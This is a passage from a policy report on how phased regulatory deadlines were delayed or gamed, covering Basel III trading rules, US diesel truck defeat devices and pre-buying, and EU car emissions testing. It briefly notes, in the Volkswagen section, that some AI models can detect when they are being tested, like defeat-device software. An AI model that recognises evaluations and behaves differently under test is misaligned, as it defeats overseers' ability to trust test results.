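This mechanism has limits, since the EU applied the rest of the package in January 2025 even though the US had not. The Commission attributes the exception for trading to intense competition between international banks in that business. Pension funds can easily trade through New York, but small businesses usually borrow from a bank in their own country.

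### Were the delays justified?

Banks say they need equal treatment and finished rules. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, supported the multiplier and asked regulators for the "remaining essential clarifications" (AFME (2026)). Banks can reasonably want final rules before building expensive systems, but the delays cause some of the uncertainty, because each one gives regulators another chance to change the text.

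US banks also argue that the trading rules overlap with the Fed's stress tests. The tests already include a sudden shock to market prices, so a bank may have to hold capital twice against the same loss. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, had raised this concern before the 2026 proposals, which pair higher capital requirements for trading with lower projected losses in the stress tests. The overlap is a good reason to adjust one of the two requirements, but it doesn't explain why the adjustment took until 2026.

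Supporters of the proposals also think US banks already have enough capital. Aiken and colleagues note that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis. When Fed governors asked how the cuts would affect the risk of bank failures, a staff member said the risk could rise "by an immaterial amount", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026).

Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposals. In his dissent, he counted more than 20 significant ways they would lower requirements below the international standard. He estimated the total cut for the most important banks at $60 billion, including a recent change to the US leverage rule. Barr argued that the reform was meant to make banks hold more capital against the kinds of trades that failed in 2008, and that the US would now relax those requirements. Kress (2026) also argued in *Courting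 Crisis* that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. In reply to Barr, a Fed economist said that requirements for market risk alone would fall by about 6 percent after the changes to the stress tests. Requirements would rise moderately if one also counts derivatives and the operational risk of trading, such as fraud or failed systems. Barr's complaint about the floor holds on either measure, because without a floor, a bank whose model underestimates risk can hold very little capital against its trades.

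### Why these rules slipped and the 2010 ratios didn't

Fading memories of the crisis probably contributed to the delays. Regulators agreed on the 2010 capital ratios only two years after the crisis. They finished the first version of the trading rules in 2016, and in March 2026 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, introduced the proposals by noting that "it has been almost two decades since the crisis". But fading memories don't explain why the EU applied the rest of the package in 2025 and not the trading rules. Regulators also softened the liquidity rule while memories of the crisis were still fresh.

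A better explanation for the banks' behavior is that building up capital early improved their published capital ratios, while complying early with the trading rules would worsen them. For example, a bank with €7 billion of common equity and €70 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10 percent. If the new calculation adds €5 billion to its risk-weighted assets, the ratio falls to 9.3 percent, although the bank is as safe as before. Investors can't correct for this because they don't know the bank's individual trades.

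Banks that expected higher requirements under the trading rules also had a reason to lobby for postponement, since each year of delay could save them money. Few large banks would have gained from postponing the 2010 targets, because nearly all of them had met those targets by 2014.

Fixing a start date in law also mattered, but less than whether the law allowed a delay. In the US, the 2025 start date was proposed but never adopted. The EU's 2024 legislation set a start date of January 1, 2025 for the whole package, but let the Commission postpone the trading rules or amend them temporarily. The Commission postponed them, while the rest of the package started on time.

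This comparison is useful because the same law covered the same banks, but it doesn't prove that the power to postpone caused the delay. Legislators probably included that power because they already expected trouble with the trading rules. They limited postponement to two years in total. After using both years, the Commission used its power to amend the rules and gave banks three more years without the extra capital.

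## US truck engines from 1998 to 2010: defeat devices and buying ahead of the deadline

Between 1987 and 1998, seven manufacturers sold 1.3 million diesel truck engines in the US with software that weakened the pollution controls during highway driving. The software changed the timing of fuel injection, which saved fuel but raised emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, to two or three times the legal limit. These figures come from *EPA Could Take Additional Steps to Help Maximize the Benefits* (2004), a study by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

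Regulators call such software a defeat device, and the Clean Air Act bans it. Using it is an extreme form of gaming the standard, since the engines passed the emissions test but exceeded the limit on the road, as Volkswagen's diesel cars later did.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department settled with the manufacturers in 1998. The companies paid $83 million in penalties, then a record for an environmental violation, and promised $109 million for research and environmental projects. Their engines had emitted 15.7 million tons of nitrogen oxides above the limit, so the penalties came to about $5 a ton, or $63 an engine. The companies also accepted a new, earlier deadline for cleaner engines, which cost them more than the penalties because they agreed to spend at least $850 million on meeting it.

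### A deadline for some manufacturers

A stricter limit of 2.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of engine work, was due to apply to all manufacturers in January 2004. The settlements required the offenders to meet it by October 2002, 15 months early.

Trucking companies had not installed the software, but they would have to buy the new engines. They wanted 18 to 24 months to test an engine on the road, and several received their first trucks for testing only in the first half of 2002. Cleaner exhaust earned the companies no money, while the new engines cut fuel economy by 2 to 10 percent and added $1,500 to $6,000 to the price of a truck that cost about $96,000.

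GAO asked ten of the largest trucking companies how they had responded to the new limit. Four had bought ahead of the deadline, each getting between 840 and 5,000 more trucks with old engines than it needed. Two had extended their leases on old trucks, and two had bought from engine makers that weren't meeting the limit. Only two had bought large numbers of trucks with the new engines.

To find out whether the rest of the industry had done the same, GAO modeled quarterly production of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind, in the US and Canada from 1992 to mid-2003. The simplest version of its equation was:

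Qₜ = β₀ + seasonal effects + β₁·ΔGDPₜ + β₂·DPₜ + β₃·CDₜ + εₜ

Q is the number of trucks built, ΔGDP is economic growth, DP is the price of diesel and ε is the error term. CD equals 1 in the six months before the deadline and 0 otherwise, so β₃ measures the part of production in those months that growth, fuel prices and the season don't explain. Other versions allowed for effects that carry over from one quarter to the next. Manufacturers built 93,000 trucks from April to September 2002, and GAO estimated that 19,000 to 24,000 of them, or 20 to 26 percent, may have been a response to the settlements.

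Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar rise of 20 to 23 percent, but they used almost the same data, so their result adds little independent evidence. The method's weakness is that β₃ also includes the effect of anything else unusual about those six months. GAO's interviews make pre-buying the most likely explanation, and one large company, Werner Enterprises, told its shareholders that it had pre-bought. True demand may have been higher than the estimate, because engine makers said they had run their factories around the clock and still couldn't fill every order.

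Orders collapsed after October, and at least one engine maker laid off all the temporary workers it had just hired. Pre-buying hurt some buyers too. One trucking company reported that idle trucks had cost it $16.3 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2003.

The staggered deadline also moved business away from the manufacturers that met it. Some figures in the table are the remainders of group totals.

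| Engine maker | Position after October 2002 | Share of Class 8 market, 1998 | Share, September 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins | Met the new limit | 31% | 21% |
| Detroit Diesel | Met the new limit | 27% | 15% |
| Mack and Volvo | Met the new limit | 15% | 14% |
| Caterpillar | Paid a penalty on each engine instead | 24% | 35% |
| Navistar | Offset its emissions in other ways | 3% | 5% |
| Mercedes | Not bound until 2004 | 0% | 10% |

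The combined market share of the companies making the cleaner engines fell from 73 to 50 percent. Regulators had set Caterpillar's penalty to match the cost of compliance, so that the company would gain no advantage by paying it. Caterpillar's share still rose by 11 percentage points, perhaps because the penalty didn't offset the advantage it got from buyers' doubts about the reliability of the cleaner engines. GAO cautions that other factors also shifted the market.

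The EPA had forecast that the early deadline would put 233,000 cleaner trucks on the road over the 15 months and prevent about 1 million tons of nitrogen oxides. After 13 months there were about 148,000, even counting engines that only partly met the limit. The forecast pace would have produced about 202,000, roughly 54,000 more. Pre-buying explains less than half of this shortfall, even if every pre-bought truck took the place of a cleaner one. The EPA had also based its forecast on truck production in 1998, a stronger year, and had not expected Mercedes to enter the market.

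### Why a single date produces a surge

Cooke (2026) recounts in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* how the scandal helped bring about much stricter limits. In January 2001 the EPA published standards for engines from model year 2007. They cut the soot limit from 0.1 to 0.01 grams and the nitrogen oxide limit from about 2.4 to 0.2 grams. Manufacturers had six years to prepare for the first step. Even so, nine of the ten trucking companies told GAO that the industry would probably buy ahead of the deadline again, in larger numbers.

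Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, explain why with a model of the freight market. A company buys a new truck if the truck's lifetime profit at least covers its price. Companies keep buying until the last truck only just breaks even:

∫₀ᵀ (P − C(t))·e^(−rt) dt = M

M is the price of a new truck, and P is the freight rate a truck earns. C(t) is the cost of running a truck of age t, which rises with t, and r is the discount rate. The owner retires the truck at age T, when running it costs as much as it earns.

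Now suppose a new standard raises M. New trucks no longer pay at the old freight rate, so that rate has to rise before anyone buys again:

dP/dM = r / (1 − e^(−rT))

At a 5 percent discount rate, a truck that lasts 15 years has to earn about $950 more a year to cover a $10,000 price increase.

If nobody expects the standard, companies stop buying trucks when it arrives. They retire old trucks without replacing them, fewer trucks compete for freight, and the freight rate rises to its new level. A company that happened to buy a truck the day before gets a windfall, because it paid the old price and collects the higher rate.

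If everyone expects the standard, many companies try to get that windfall by buying extra trucks just before the date, which pushes the freight rate below its old level. The extra buying stops when the losses from this temporary dip cancel out the later gains. Sales then fall further than they would have without the pre-buying, because companies already have more trucks than they need. Over the long run, companies buy the same number of trucks as they would have if the standard had surprised them.

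Pre-buying could raise or lower pollution. Pre-bought trucks are dirtier than the ones companies would have bought later, but the dip in freight rates also leads companies to retire their oldest and dirtiest trucks early. That benefit is temporary, because the oldest trucks would have been retired soon anyway, and the pre-bought trucks keep running for years after that.

The surge is larger when the price rises more on a single day. Suppose a truck costs $100,000 and a company pays 5 percent interest, so buying a year early costs $5,000. If the price will jump by $10,000 on a single date, buying up to two years early saves money. If the price will rise by $2,500 a year in four steps, avoiding one step justifies buying only six months early. Avoiding all four means buying at least three years early, which costs $15,000 to save $10,000. This is why Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing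 standards in gradually. Gradually raising the share of engines that must comply has a similar effect if manufacturers spread the extra cost over all their trucks.

They also suggest credits for early compliance. A manufacturer that sells clean engines before the deadline may sell some old ones after it, so the deadline is not buyers' last chance to get an old engine. Buyers can also try out the new engines before they have to rely on them. The 1998 settlements included a simple version of this, which let a manufacturer sell one noncomplying engine after October 2002 for each cleaner engine it had sold before then.

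Credits can reward companies for what they would have done anyway. When the EPA proposed early credits for its next standard, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *The Inequity of Early Credit Incentives in EPA's Proposed Heavy-Duty Emissions Rules* (2022) that some would give manufacturers a windfall for vehicles that state rules were already bringing to market. Manufacturers could then use those credits to sell more dirty trucks later.

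### Averaging and credits from 2007 to 2010

The 2007 standards included a gradual phase-in, but only for nitrogen oxides. Half of the engines sold from 2007 to 2009 had to meet the 0.2-gram limit, as did all engines sold from 2010. The soot limit applied to every new engine from 2007 and required an advanced exhaust filter, so the cost of a truck still jumped that year.

Manufacturers could also average their emissions. If engine size and lifetime are the same, a manufacturer complies when:

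Σ nᵢ·(S − eᵢ) ≥ 0

Here n is the number of engines of type i, e is the level at which the manufacturer certifies them and S is the standard. If S is 0.2 grams, three engines at 0.1 make up for one at 0.5. A manufacturer that does better than the standard earns credits, which it can bank for later years or sell to a competitor.

In practice, most manufacturers met the phase-in by certifying all their engines at about 1.2 grams, according to Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*. If half of a manufacturer's engines had met 0.2 grams and the other half had stayed at 2.4, the average would have been 1.3. Engines could meet the 1.2 gram level without selective catalytic reduction, a system that injects a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Most engines needed that system from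 2010.

Averaging turned a phase-in by share of engines sold into a two-step cut for nearly every engine, first to 1.2 grams and then to 0.2. Total emissions came out about the same as if half the engines had been fully clean, so averaging wasn't gaming the rule. But few fleets or mechanics gained experience with the harder technology before it became necessary.

It also reduced the extra nitrogen oxide caused by pre-buying. A 2006 truck emitted roughly twice as much nitrogen oxide as the 2007 truck it displaced, rather than 12 times as much, but it still emitted ten times as much soot.

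### Did companies really buy early?

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins tested their model on monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from GDP, the oil price, the season and the year, then compared the predictions with actual sales. In the seven months before July 2007, which they treat as the start of the standard, companies bought 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than predicted. In the seven months after, companies bought 4,700 to 5,200 fewer a month than predicted. Sales averaged about 14,400 trucks a month.

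The estimated surge depends heavily on the choice of months. It is about 2,200 trucks a month with a five-month window and 7,400 with a six-month window. The paper attributes this to the oil price, which rose 66 percent in 2007 and whose effect is hard to separate from that of the standard.

A more serious problem is that their basic model gives each calendar year its own average, which forces the prediction errors within a year to cancel out. High sales in early 2007 therefore automatically go with low sales later that year. A surge that lasted throughout 2006 would not show up, because it would simply raise the 2006 average. The near-perfect match between surge and slump is thus weaker support for the theory than it seems.

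Freeman and colleagues at the consultancy ERM avoided part of this problem by comparing heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standard didn't cover. Three environmental groups had commissioned the study to check whether such standards eliminated factory jobs. The researchers found no significant effect on employment and concluded that there was "no firm basis" for believing in a material effect on sales.

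Their own tables are less clear-cut. The researchers counted a change in sales as pre-buying only if there was both a surge and a slump. Combined sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38 percent above the model's prediction in the second half of 2006, but did not drop significantly in early 2007. Sales of Class 8 trucks alone met both conditions, at 45 percent above expectations in 2006 and 23 percent below in 2007.

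They discount this result because the drop came in the second half of 2007, and companies tend to stop buying trucks when they expect a recession. That may explain the slump, but it can't explain the high sales in 2006. *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards*, a summary by one of the sponsors, the Natural Resources Defense Council, goes further than the study and reports no significant impact on employment, production or sales "in any instance".

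The study also compares earlier estimates for 2007, including those by two consultancies, NERA and ACT Research, and two EPA contractors, ERG and EERA.

| Estimate | Effect before the standard | Effect after the standard |
|---|---|---|
| NERA, 2008 | 119,000 extra Class 8 trucks in 24 months | 183,000 fewer in 24 months |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | 32,000 extra Class 8 trucks in 7 months | 36,000 fewer in 7 months |
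| ERG and EERA, 2021 | None found | 15% fewer Class 8 trucks in 6 months |
| ACT Research, 2022 | 147,000 extra Class 6 to 8 trucks in 21 months | No separate estimate |
| Freeman and colleagues, 12-month version | Class 8 sales 45% above expectations | Class 8 sales 23% below expectations |

The Union of Concerned Scientists, another of the sponsors, treats the disagreement as a reason to doubt the whole effect. Its *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic Just a Bunch of Hot Air* notes that the industry paid for two of the four earlier studies. Those two found the largest effects. But Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for strict truck standards, so an interest in weaker rules can't explain their result.

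In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022), Kenny Vieth, the president of the industry research firm ACT Research, called the ERM study nonsense. He argued that companies pre-buy only if they want to and can afford to. In 2010 they wanted to, but the recession had left them without credit or profits. In 2014 they had no reason to, because the new trucks saved about 2,900 gallons of fuel a year, which soon made up for a price increase of about $6,000.

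This is a sensible account of how a company decides, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since a missing surge can always be explained. It also conflicts with the claim by the dealers' association NADA that orders for old-style trucks "poured in" during 2009, when Vieth thinks pre-buying was impossible.

The evidence for 2002 is also mixed. Freeman and colleagues found that truck sales in the six months before October 2002 were 21 percent below expectations, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no surge as strong as the one in 2007. But truck production had been falling since 2000, so companies could have been pre-buying even though total truck sales were still poor compared with car sales. GAO's interview evidence that pre-buying happened is stronger than its regression estimate of how much there was.

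Companies probably pre-bought trucks before the 2007 standard. Four of the five analyses in the table, with different methods and sponsors, found unusually high sales before the standard took effect, and only ERG and EERA found none. The number of trucks pre-bought is much less certain. Estimates range from zero to well over 100,000, which is too wide a range to guide policy. The largest estimates treat all unusually high sales over two years as pre-buying, although the economy was also strong.

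### Old trucks that stay on the road

Even a large surge may matter less than how long companies keep their existing trucks. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025), Lohawala, Linn and colleagues at the research institute Resources for the Future rebuilt the EPA's forecast for the 2007 standard, then replaced its assumptions about sales, scrappage, mileage and emission rates with what had happened by 2022.

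The EPA had underestimated nitrogen oxide emissions by 0.71 million tons with the standard and by 0.59 million tons without it. The standard's benefit was therefore 0.12 million tons smaller than forecast. The EPA's largest error was expecting companies to scrap old trucks sooner than they did. An earlier version of the study looked at pre-buying separately and found it had a minimal effect on emissions in 2022.

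Trucks were scrapped more slowly than the EPA had expected, which raised emissions both with and without the standard. Taken alone, slow scrappage made the standard's benefit about 0.52 million tons larger than the EPA had forecast, probably because clean trucks also last longer than expected, and without the standard those trucks would have been dirty. Other errors had the opposite effect, in particular the EPA's assumption that old trucks would drive fewer miles than they did.

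The study is limited as evidence on pre-buying because it measures emissions 15 years later. Many 2006 trucks had probably been retired by then, so the extra pollution in the years just after 2007 could have been greater.

The 1998 settlements had the same problem with old engines. Manufacturers had to supply kits that corrected the software, and the EPA expected 856,000 trucks to receive them when owners had their engines rebuilt. It forecast that the kits would prevent about 3 million tons of nitrogen oxide emissions, three times as much as the early deadline would. By September 2003 only about 103,000 trucks had the correction, 43,000 of them through voluntary programs. Owners were running their engines longer before rebuilding them, and many trucks were too old to be worth the expense.

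Trucks last so long that a standard for new ones can take decades to reach most of those in use. A regulator who wants faster results has to deal with the old trucks directly. In 2003 California and several other states were considering making the software correction compulsory. AI developers replace their models within months, so this delay should be shorter for AI.

### The 2027 standard

In December 2022 the EPA finalized its next standard, for engines from model year 2027. It cuts the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.2 to 0.035 grams, according to the research group ICCT (2023). Vieth predicted that truck prices would rise by as much as $20,000 to $25,000 and that companies would buy ahead on a massive scale in 2025 and 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking later published a more modest forecast of "a strategic prebuy" in the second half of 2026, although some fleets said they were already buying ahead.

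In July 2026, less than six months before 2027 began, the EPA proposed changing the standard. *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the agency kept the numerical limit but targeted requirements that manufacturers blamed for higher costs. The proposal would reduce the mileage over which a truck has to meet the limit, according to Law360's *EPA Floats Compliance Changes To Truck Emission Regs*, and drop a planned extension of the warranty on emission controls, according to *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026). It would also let manufacturers pay penalties instead of complying, as Caterpillar did in 2002.

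The most disputed change involves engines that run out of the fluid needed for selective catalytic reduction. These engines currently lose power, and the EPA wants to end that. Without the fluid, emissions can rise as much as a hundredfold, according to Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others' *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). The groups calculated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without it, total nitrogen oxide emissions from 2027 to 2055 would be up to 38 percent higher. They assumed the 2 percent because nobody knows how many drivers would stop refilling the tank, but they say the EPA made no estimate of its own.

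Like the EU's multiplier for bank trading rules, the proposal keeps the date but weakens the rule's effect. In mid-November 2026, fleets were still waiting for the final version, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026). A week later, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) reported that truck makers remained divided over when to launch their new engines. If the EPA lets manufacturers pay penalties instead of complying, one that launches on time could lose customers to competitors still selling older engines, as Cummins and Detroit Diesel did after 2002.

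## European car emissions limits: gaming the test while the limits tightened

Until 2017 the EU judged a new car's exhaust with one laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers while instruments analyzed the exhaust. Regulators used the results to enforce separate limits on nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide. Both limits tightened over many years, but both kinds of emissions fell much more in the laboratory than on the road.

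### Nitrogen oxides and Volkswagen

Under the Euro 5 standard, a diesel car could emit up to 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. Euro 6 cut that to 80. EU lawmakers agreed on both limits in 2007, and the lower one began to apply to new models in 2014, so manufacturers had seven years to prepare.

The law required cars to meet the limits in real driving too, but authorities checked only in the laboratory. Controls for nitrogen oxides can use up fluid, burn extra fuel or wear out parts, so a manufacturer could save money by running them at full strength only under test conditions. This weakness was publicly known by 1998, when the campaign group Transport & Environment published a report on "cycle beating".

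In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of gaming emissions tests with a defeat device, as US truck engine makers had done in the 1990s. The device was software that could detect the test, as some AI models now can, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide had it. Other manufacturers soon faced lawsuits. Reynaert (2020) notes in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* that the scandal revealed most EU carmakers were breaking the pollutant limits.

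### A road test with a multiplier

A road test is harder to game, because traffic, hills and weather differ on every trip. In the EU's version, called Real Driving Emissions, a tester drives the car in ordinary traffic with portable measuring equipment attached. Member states agreed on how to phase in its limits on October 28, 2015, less than six weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke. They multiplied the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor":

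road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The dates and factors below come from DieselNet's *EU’s TCMV votes to adopt key elements to Real Driving Emissions test* and from *Real Driving Emissions* by AECC, a trade group for makers of emission controls.

| New models | All new cars | Conformity factor | Road limit for a Euro 6 diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | – | None, measurement only | None |
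| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.5, later cut to 1.43 | 120 mg/km, later 114 |

A model approved before September 2017 could stay on sale for two more years without meeting any road limit.

The European Commission wanted to give manufacturers time to adapt and to allow for errors in the portable equipment, according to EUbusiness. But measurement error explains less than half of the first allowance. A factor of 2.1 let cars exceed the limit by 110%, and the Commission later put the margin for error at 43%. A review of more than 550 tests then found that 23% would be enough, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* reported. The rest of the first allowance was extra time for companies that had known the limit since 2007, which the Commission granted after they lobbied for it, according to BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions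 tests in 'landmark' court ruling*.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued the Commission and won in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018) explains that the Commission could write test procedures but had no power to change a limit set by lawmakers. The court added that with an allowance this large, nobody could tell whether a car met Euro 6. It let the higher limits stand temporarily so that the EU could change the law. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2019) then proposed writing the factors into the law.

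Germany, Hungary and the Commission also appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed the cities' case, holding that the rule didn't directly concern them because they could still restrict polluting cars on their own streets (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022)). It never decided whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. By then the 2.1 factor had been out of use for a year, so almost six years of litigation had not shortened the period in which it applied.

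The road test itself seems to have worked. The Commission credits it with a major fall in emissions from new models, which is plausible because manufacturers could no longer pass the test by tuning cars for one fixed sequence of speeds.

### The carbon dioxide target

The carbon dioxide rule limited the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sold in a year. The Commission proposed it in 2007, when the market average was about 147 grams per kilometer, and it became law in 2009. The target of 130 grams applied in full from 2015. A manufacturer complied when:

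Σ qⱼ·(eⱼ − f(wⱼ)) / Σ qⱼ ≤ 130, where f(w) = 0.046·(w − 1,370)

Here q is the number of cars of model j sold, e the model's official emissions and w its weight in kilograms. The function f gives heavy cars an allowance. The target was about 143 grams for an SUV of 1,650 kilograms and about 124 for a compact car of 1,250 kilograms. Germany, whose manufacturers sell heavier cars, had lobbied for a steep allowance, and France and Italy had wanted none.

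A manufacturer whose emissions stayed at the 2007 average would have owed about €1,280 per car for missing the target, when the average car sold for €22,250.

The phase-in worked by leaving out each manufacturer's dirtiest cars. Only the best-performing 65 percent counted in 2012, 75 percent in 2013 and 80 percent in 2014, according to the European Environment Agency. Suppose a company sells 100 cars a year and never changes them: 40 emit 110 grams, 25 emit 130, 15 emit 150 and 20 emit 190. Ignoring weight, its results would be:

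| Year | Cars counted | Average of those cars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Best 65 | 117.7 g | Passes |
| 2013 | Best 75 | 122.0 g | Passes |
| 2014 | Best 80 | 123.8 g | Passes |
| 2015 | All 100 | 137.0 g | 7 g over |

The company's true average is 137 grams in every year. Almost the whole burden falls in 2015, when the 20 dirtiest cars start to count, even though the schedule looks gradual.

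The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave very clean cars a bonus called a super-credit. A car that emitted less than 50 grams counted as 3.5 cars in 2012 and 2013, 2.5 in 2014, 1.5 in 2015 and one from 2016. If the company in the example replaced four of its 110-gram cars with electric ones in 2015, its true average would be 132.6 grams. The four electric cars would count as six, so its official average would be 130.0 and it would pass.

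Manufacturers barely needed the easy early steps. Most met the full 2015 target by 2011, and all did by 2014. On paper, they complied about as early as the banks did with Basel III.

### How much of the improvement was real

Reynaert studied car sales from 1998 to 2011 in seven countries that make up about 90 percent of the EU market. Average official emissions fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2011. Manufacturers could have achieved this by selling smaller or weaker cars, but average weight and horsepower rose slightly. To separate technology from the choice of cars, Reynaert estimated:

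log(eⱼᵧ) = ζᵧ + η·log(xⱼᵧ) + εⱼᵧ

e stands for the emissions of engine version j in year y, x for features such as weight and horsepower, and ε for the error. The term ζ measures how much a car with given features emits in a given year. If ζ falls, cars are getting cleaner without getting smaller or less powerful.

Reynaert ran this equation on official emissions and then on road emissions for the same cars. The road figures come from *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019), which used records from a Dutch fuel-card company. More than 250,000 drivers had entered their odometer readings when they bought fuel, so the records show how much fuel each car used per kilometer, which is proportional to its carbon dioxide emissions.

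| Year | Improvement in official emissions | Improvement on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2006 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 2007 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2008 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2009 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 2011 | 3.2% | 1.3% |

After the announcement, annual progress was 2.6 percentage points faster in the laboratory and 0.8 points faster on the road than it had been from 1999 to 2007. So about 30 percent of the acceleration was real, and Reynaert attributes the other 70 percent to gaming.

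The 70 percent figure applies only to the acceleration. Over the last four years in the table, technology cut official emissions by about 13 percent and road emissions by about 6 percent, so a little under half of the total official improvement occurred on the road.

The gap kept growing after 2011. Reynaert and Sallee found that it was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but that 2014 models burned over 50 percent more fuel on the road than in the test. They estimated that about 65 percent of the official gains since the policy began were false. Most of the drivers in their data had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could inflate the gap in every year, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew so much.

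Reynaert also simulated the EU rule alone and found that a standard meant to cut emissions by 18 percent cut them by only 5 percent. Reynaert assumed the 30–70 split in the simulation, so the result isn't independent evidence of gaming. In the same model, a target without the weight allowance would have cut emissions by 11 percent.

National car taxes gave manufacturers another reason to seek a low emissions rating. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands all tied these taxes to official emissions. A manufacturer that gamed the test could therefore avoid EU fines and make its cars cheaper to own.

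### Time to tune for the test

Manufacturers didn't need secret software for much of the gaming. They taped over the seams of test cars, removed side mirrors and overinflated the tires, according to Reynaert and Sallee. They could also tune an engine for the speeds and accelerations in the test. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars, and manufacturers paid the laboratories that ran the tests. A European Parliament evaluation later blamed car-making countries for failing to enforce the rules.

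The EU had used the same test for about a decade before 2007, mainly for pollutant limits and consumer labels, and manufacturers had not gamed the fuel figures much. Once a low fuel-use rating could help a manufacturer avoid a fine, the rating became a poor measure of real fuel use. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a manufacturer with honest competitors gains roughly three times as much from gaming the test when the target is binding.

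The test stayed the same for the eight years between the target's announcement and its full application. The table shows that engineers used that time both to make new engines more efficient and to make them do better in the test.

It's less clear that a shorter phase-in would have reduced gaming. Manufacturers can tape up a car for a test in an afternoon, but they need years to design an engine, so a shorter deadline might have led them to rely even more on tricks like taping. We can't tell from the data, because all the large manufacturers had the same schedule. The EU's clearer mistake was tightening the limit during those years without fixing the test.

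Reynaert and Sallee estimate that car buyers gained from the gaming overall, even when it fooled them, because it kept cars cheaper. Everyone else was harmed by the missing emission cuts, and they put that climate damage at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

### The 2025 target becomes a three-year average

The EU kept lowering the carbon dioxide limit, and in 2019 it set a target for 2025. In September 2024, less than four months before that target applied, the carmakers' association ACEA asked for relief. Fortune (2024) reported that ACEA's president, Renault chief executive Luca de Meo, said weak demand for electric cars could force the industry to build about 2 million fewer cars or pay about €15 billion in fines. Manufacturers could reasonably complain that they can't make people buy electric cars, but they had known the target for more than five years, and some had prepared much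 better than others.

Volvo's sales in 2023 already met the 2025 target, according to Transport & Environment figures cited in Fastmarkets' *European automotive producers claim growing decarbonization pains*. Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Peugeot, was close. Volkswagen was 22 grams short and Ford 24. Carlos Tavares, then head of Stellantis, said it would be "surreal to change the rules now" (BNN Bloomberg, *Stellantis Opposes Any Delay in EU Rules on Vehicle Emissions*, 2024). Environmental campaigners called ACEA's appeal a "self-serving stunt".

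Companies in the charging and electricity industries opposed a proposed compromise that would allow averaging over several years. They argued that it would penalize firms that had invested in compliance and invite attacks on the 2030 and 2035 targets, Agence Europe reported.

In 2025 the European Parliament backed the change by 458 votes to 101, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emissions*. A manufacturer now has to keep its average for 2025 to 2027 at or below the average of its three annual targets. If its sales are steady, a manufacturer that misses its 2025 target by 12 grams can compensate by beating its target by 6 grams in each of the next two years. Regulators will assess compliance and calculate fines only at the end of the three years, under the text published by the Council of the EU.

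This is milder than a postponement, because a manufacturer has to make up for any year over the limit. But it can do so afterwards, whereas a US truck engine maker had to earn credits before using them. A manufacturer that is behind in 2026 also has a strong incentive to get the rules changed again before it has to catch up.

Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, expected to miss the 2025 target and make up for it with cheaper electric models, according to Autocar's *Car makers back plan to relax EU CO2 rules*. Stellantis, which Tavares had left by then, welcomed the change. Volvo was "surprised and frustrated" and criticized its competitors for lobbying. EU rules let manufacturers pool their fleets and comply as one, so a company that is ahead, as Volvo was, can charge others to join its pool. Competitors with two more years to catch up would probably pay less to join.

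### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Efforts to weaken later targets came quickly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed weakening the 2035 target, which would have ended sales of new gasoline and diesel cars. On November 4, 2026, the Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 to weaken it further. The table combines figures from Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*, Leroy's *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (2026), and amendments that ACEA drafted.

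| Version | Cut in new-car emissions by 2035, compared with 2021 | Averaging period around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 100% | None |
| Commission proposal | 90% | 2030–2032 |
| ACEA's request | 80% | 2028–2032 |
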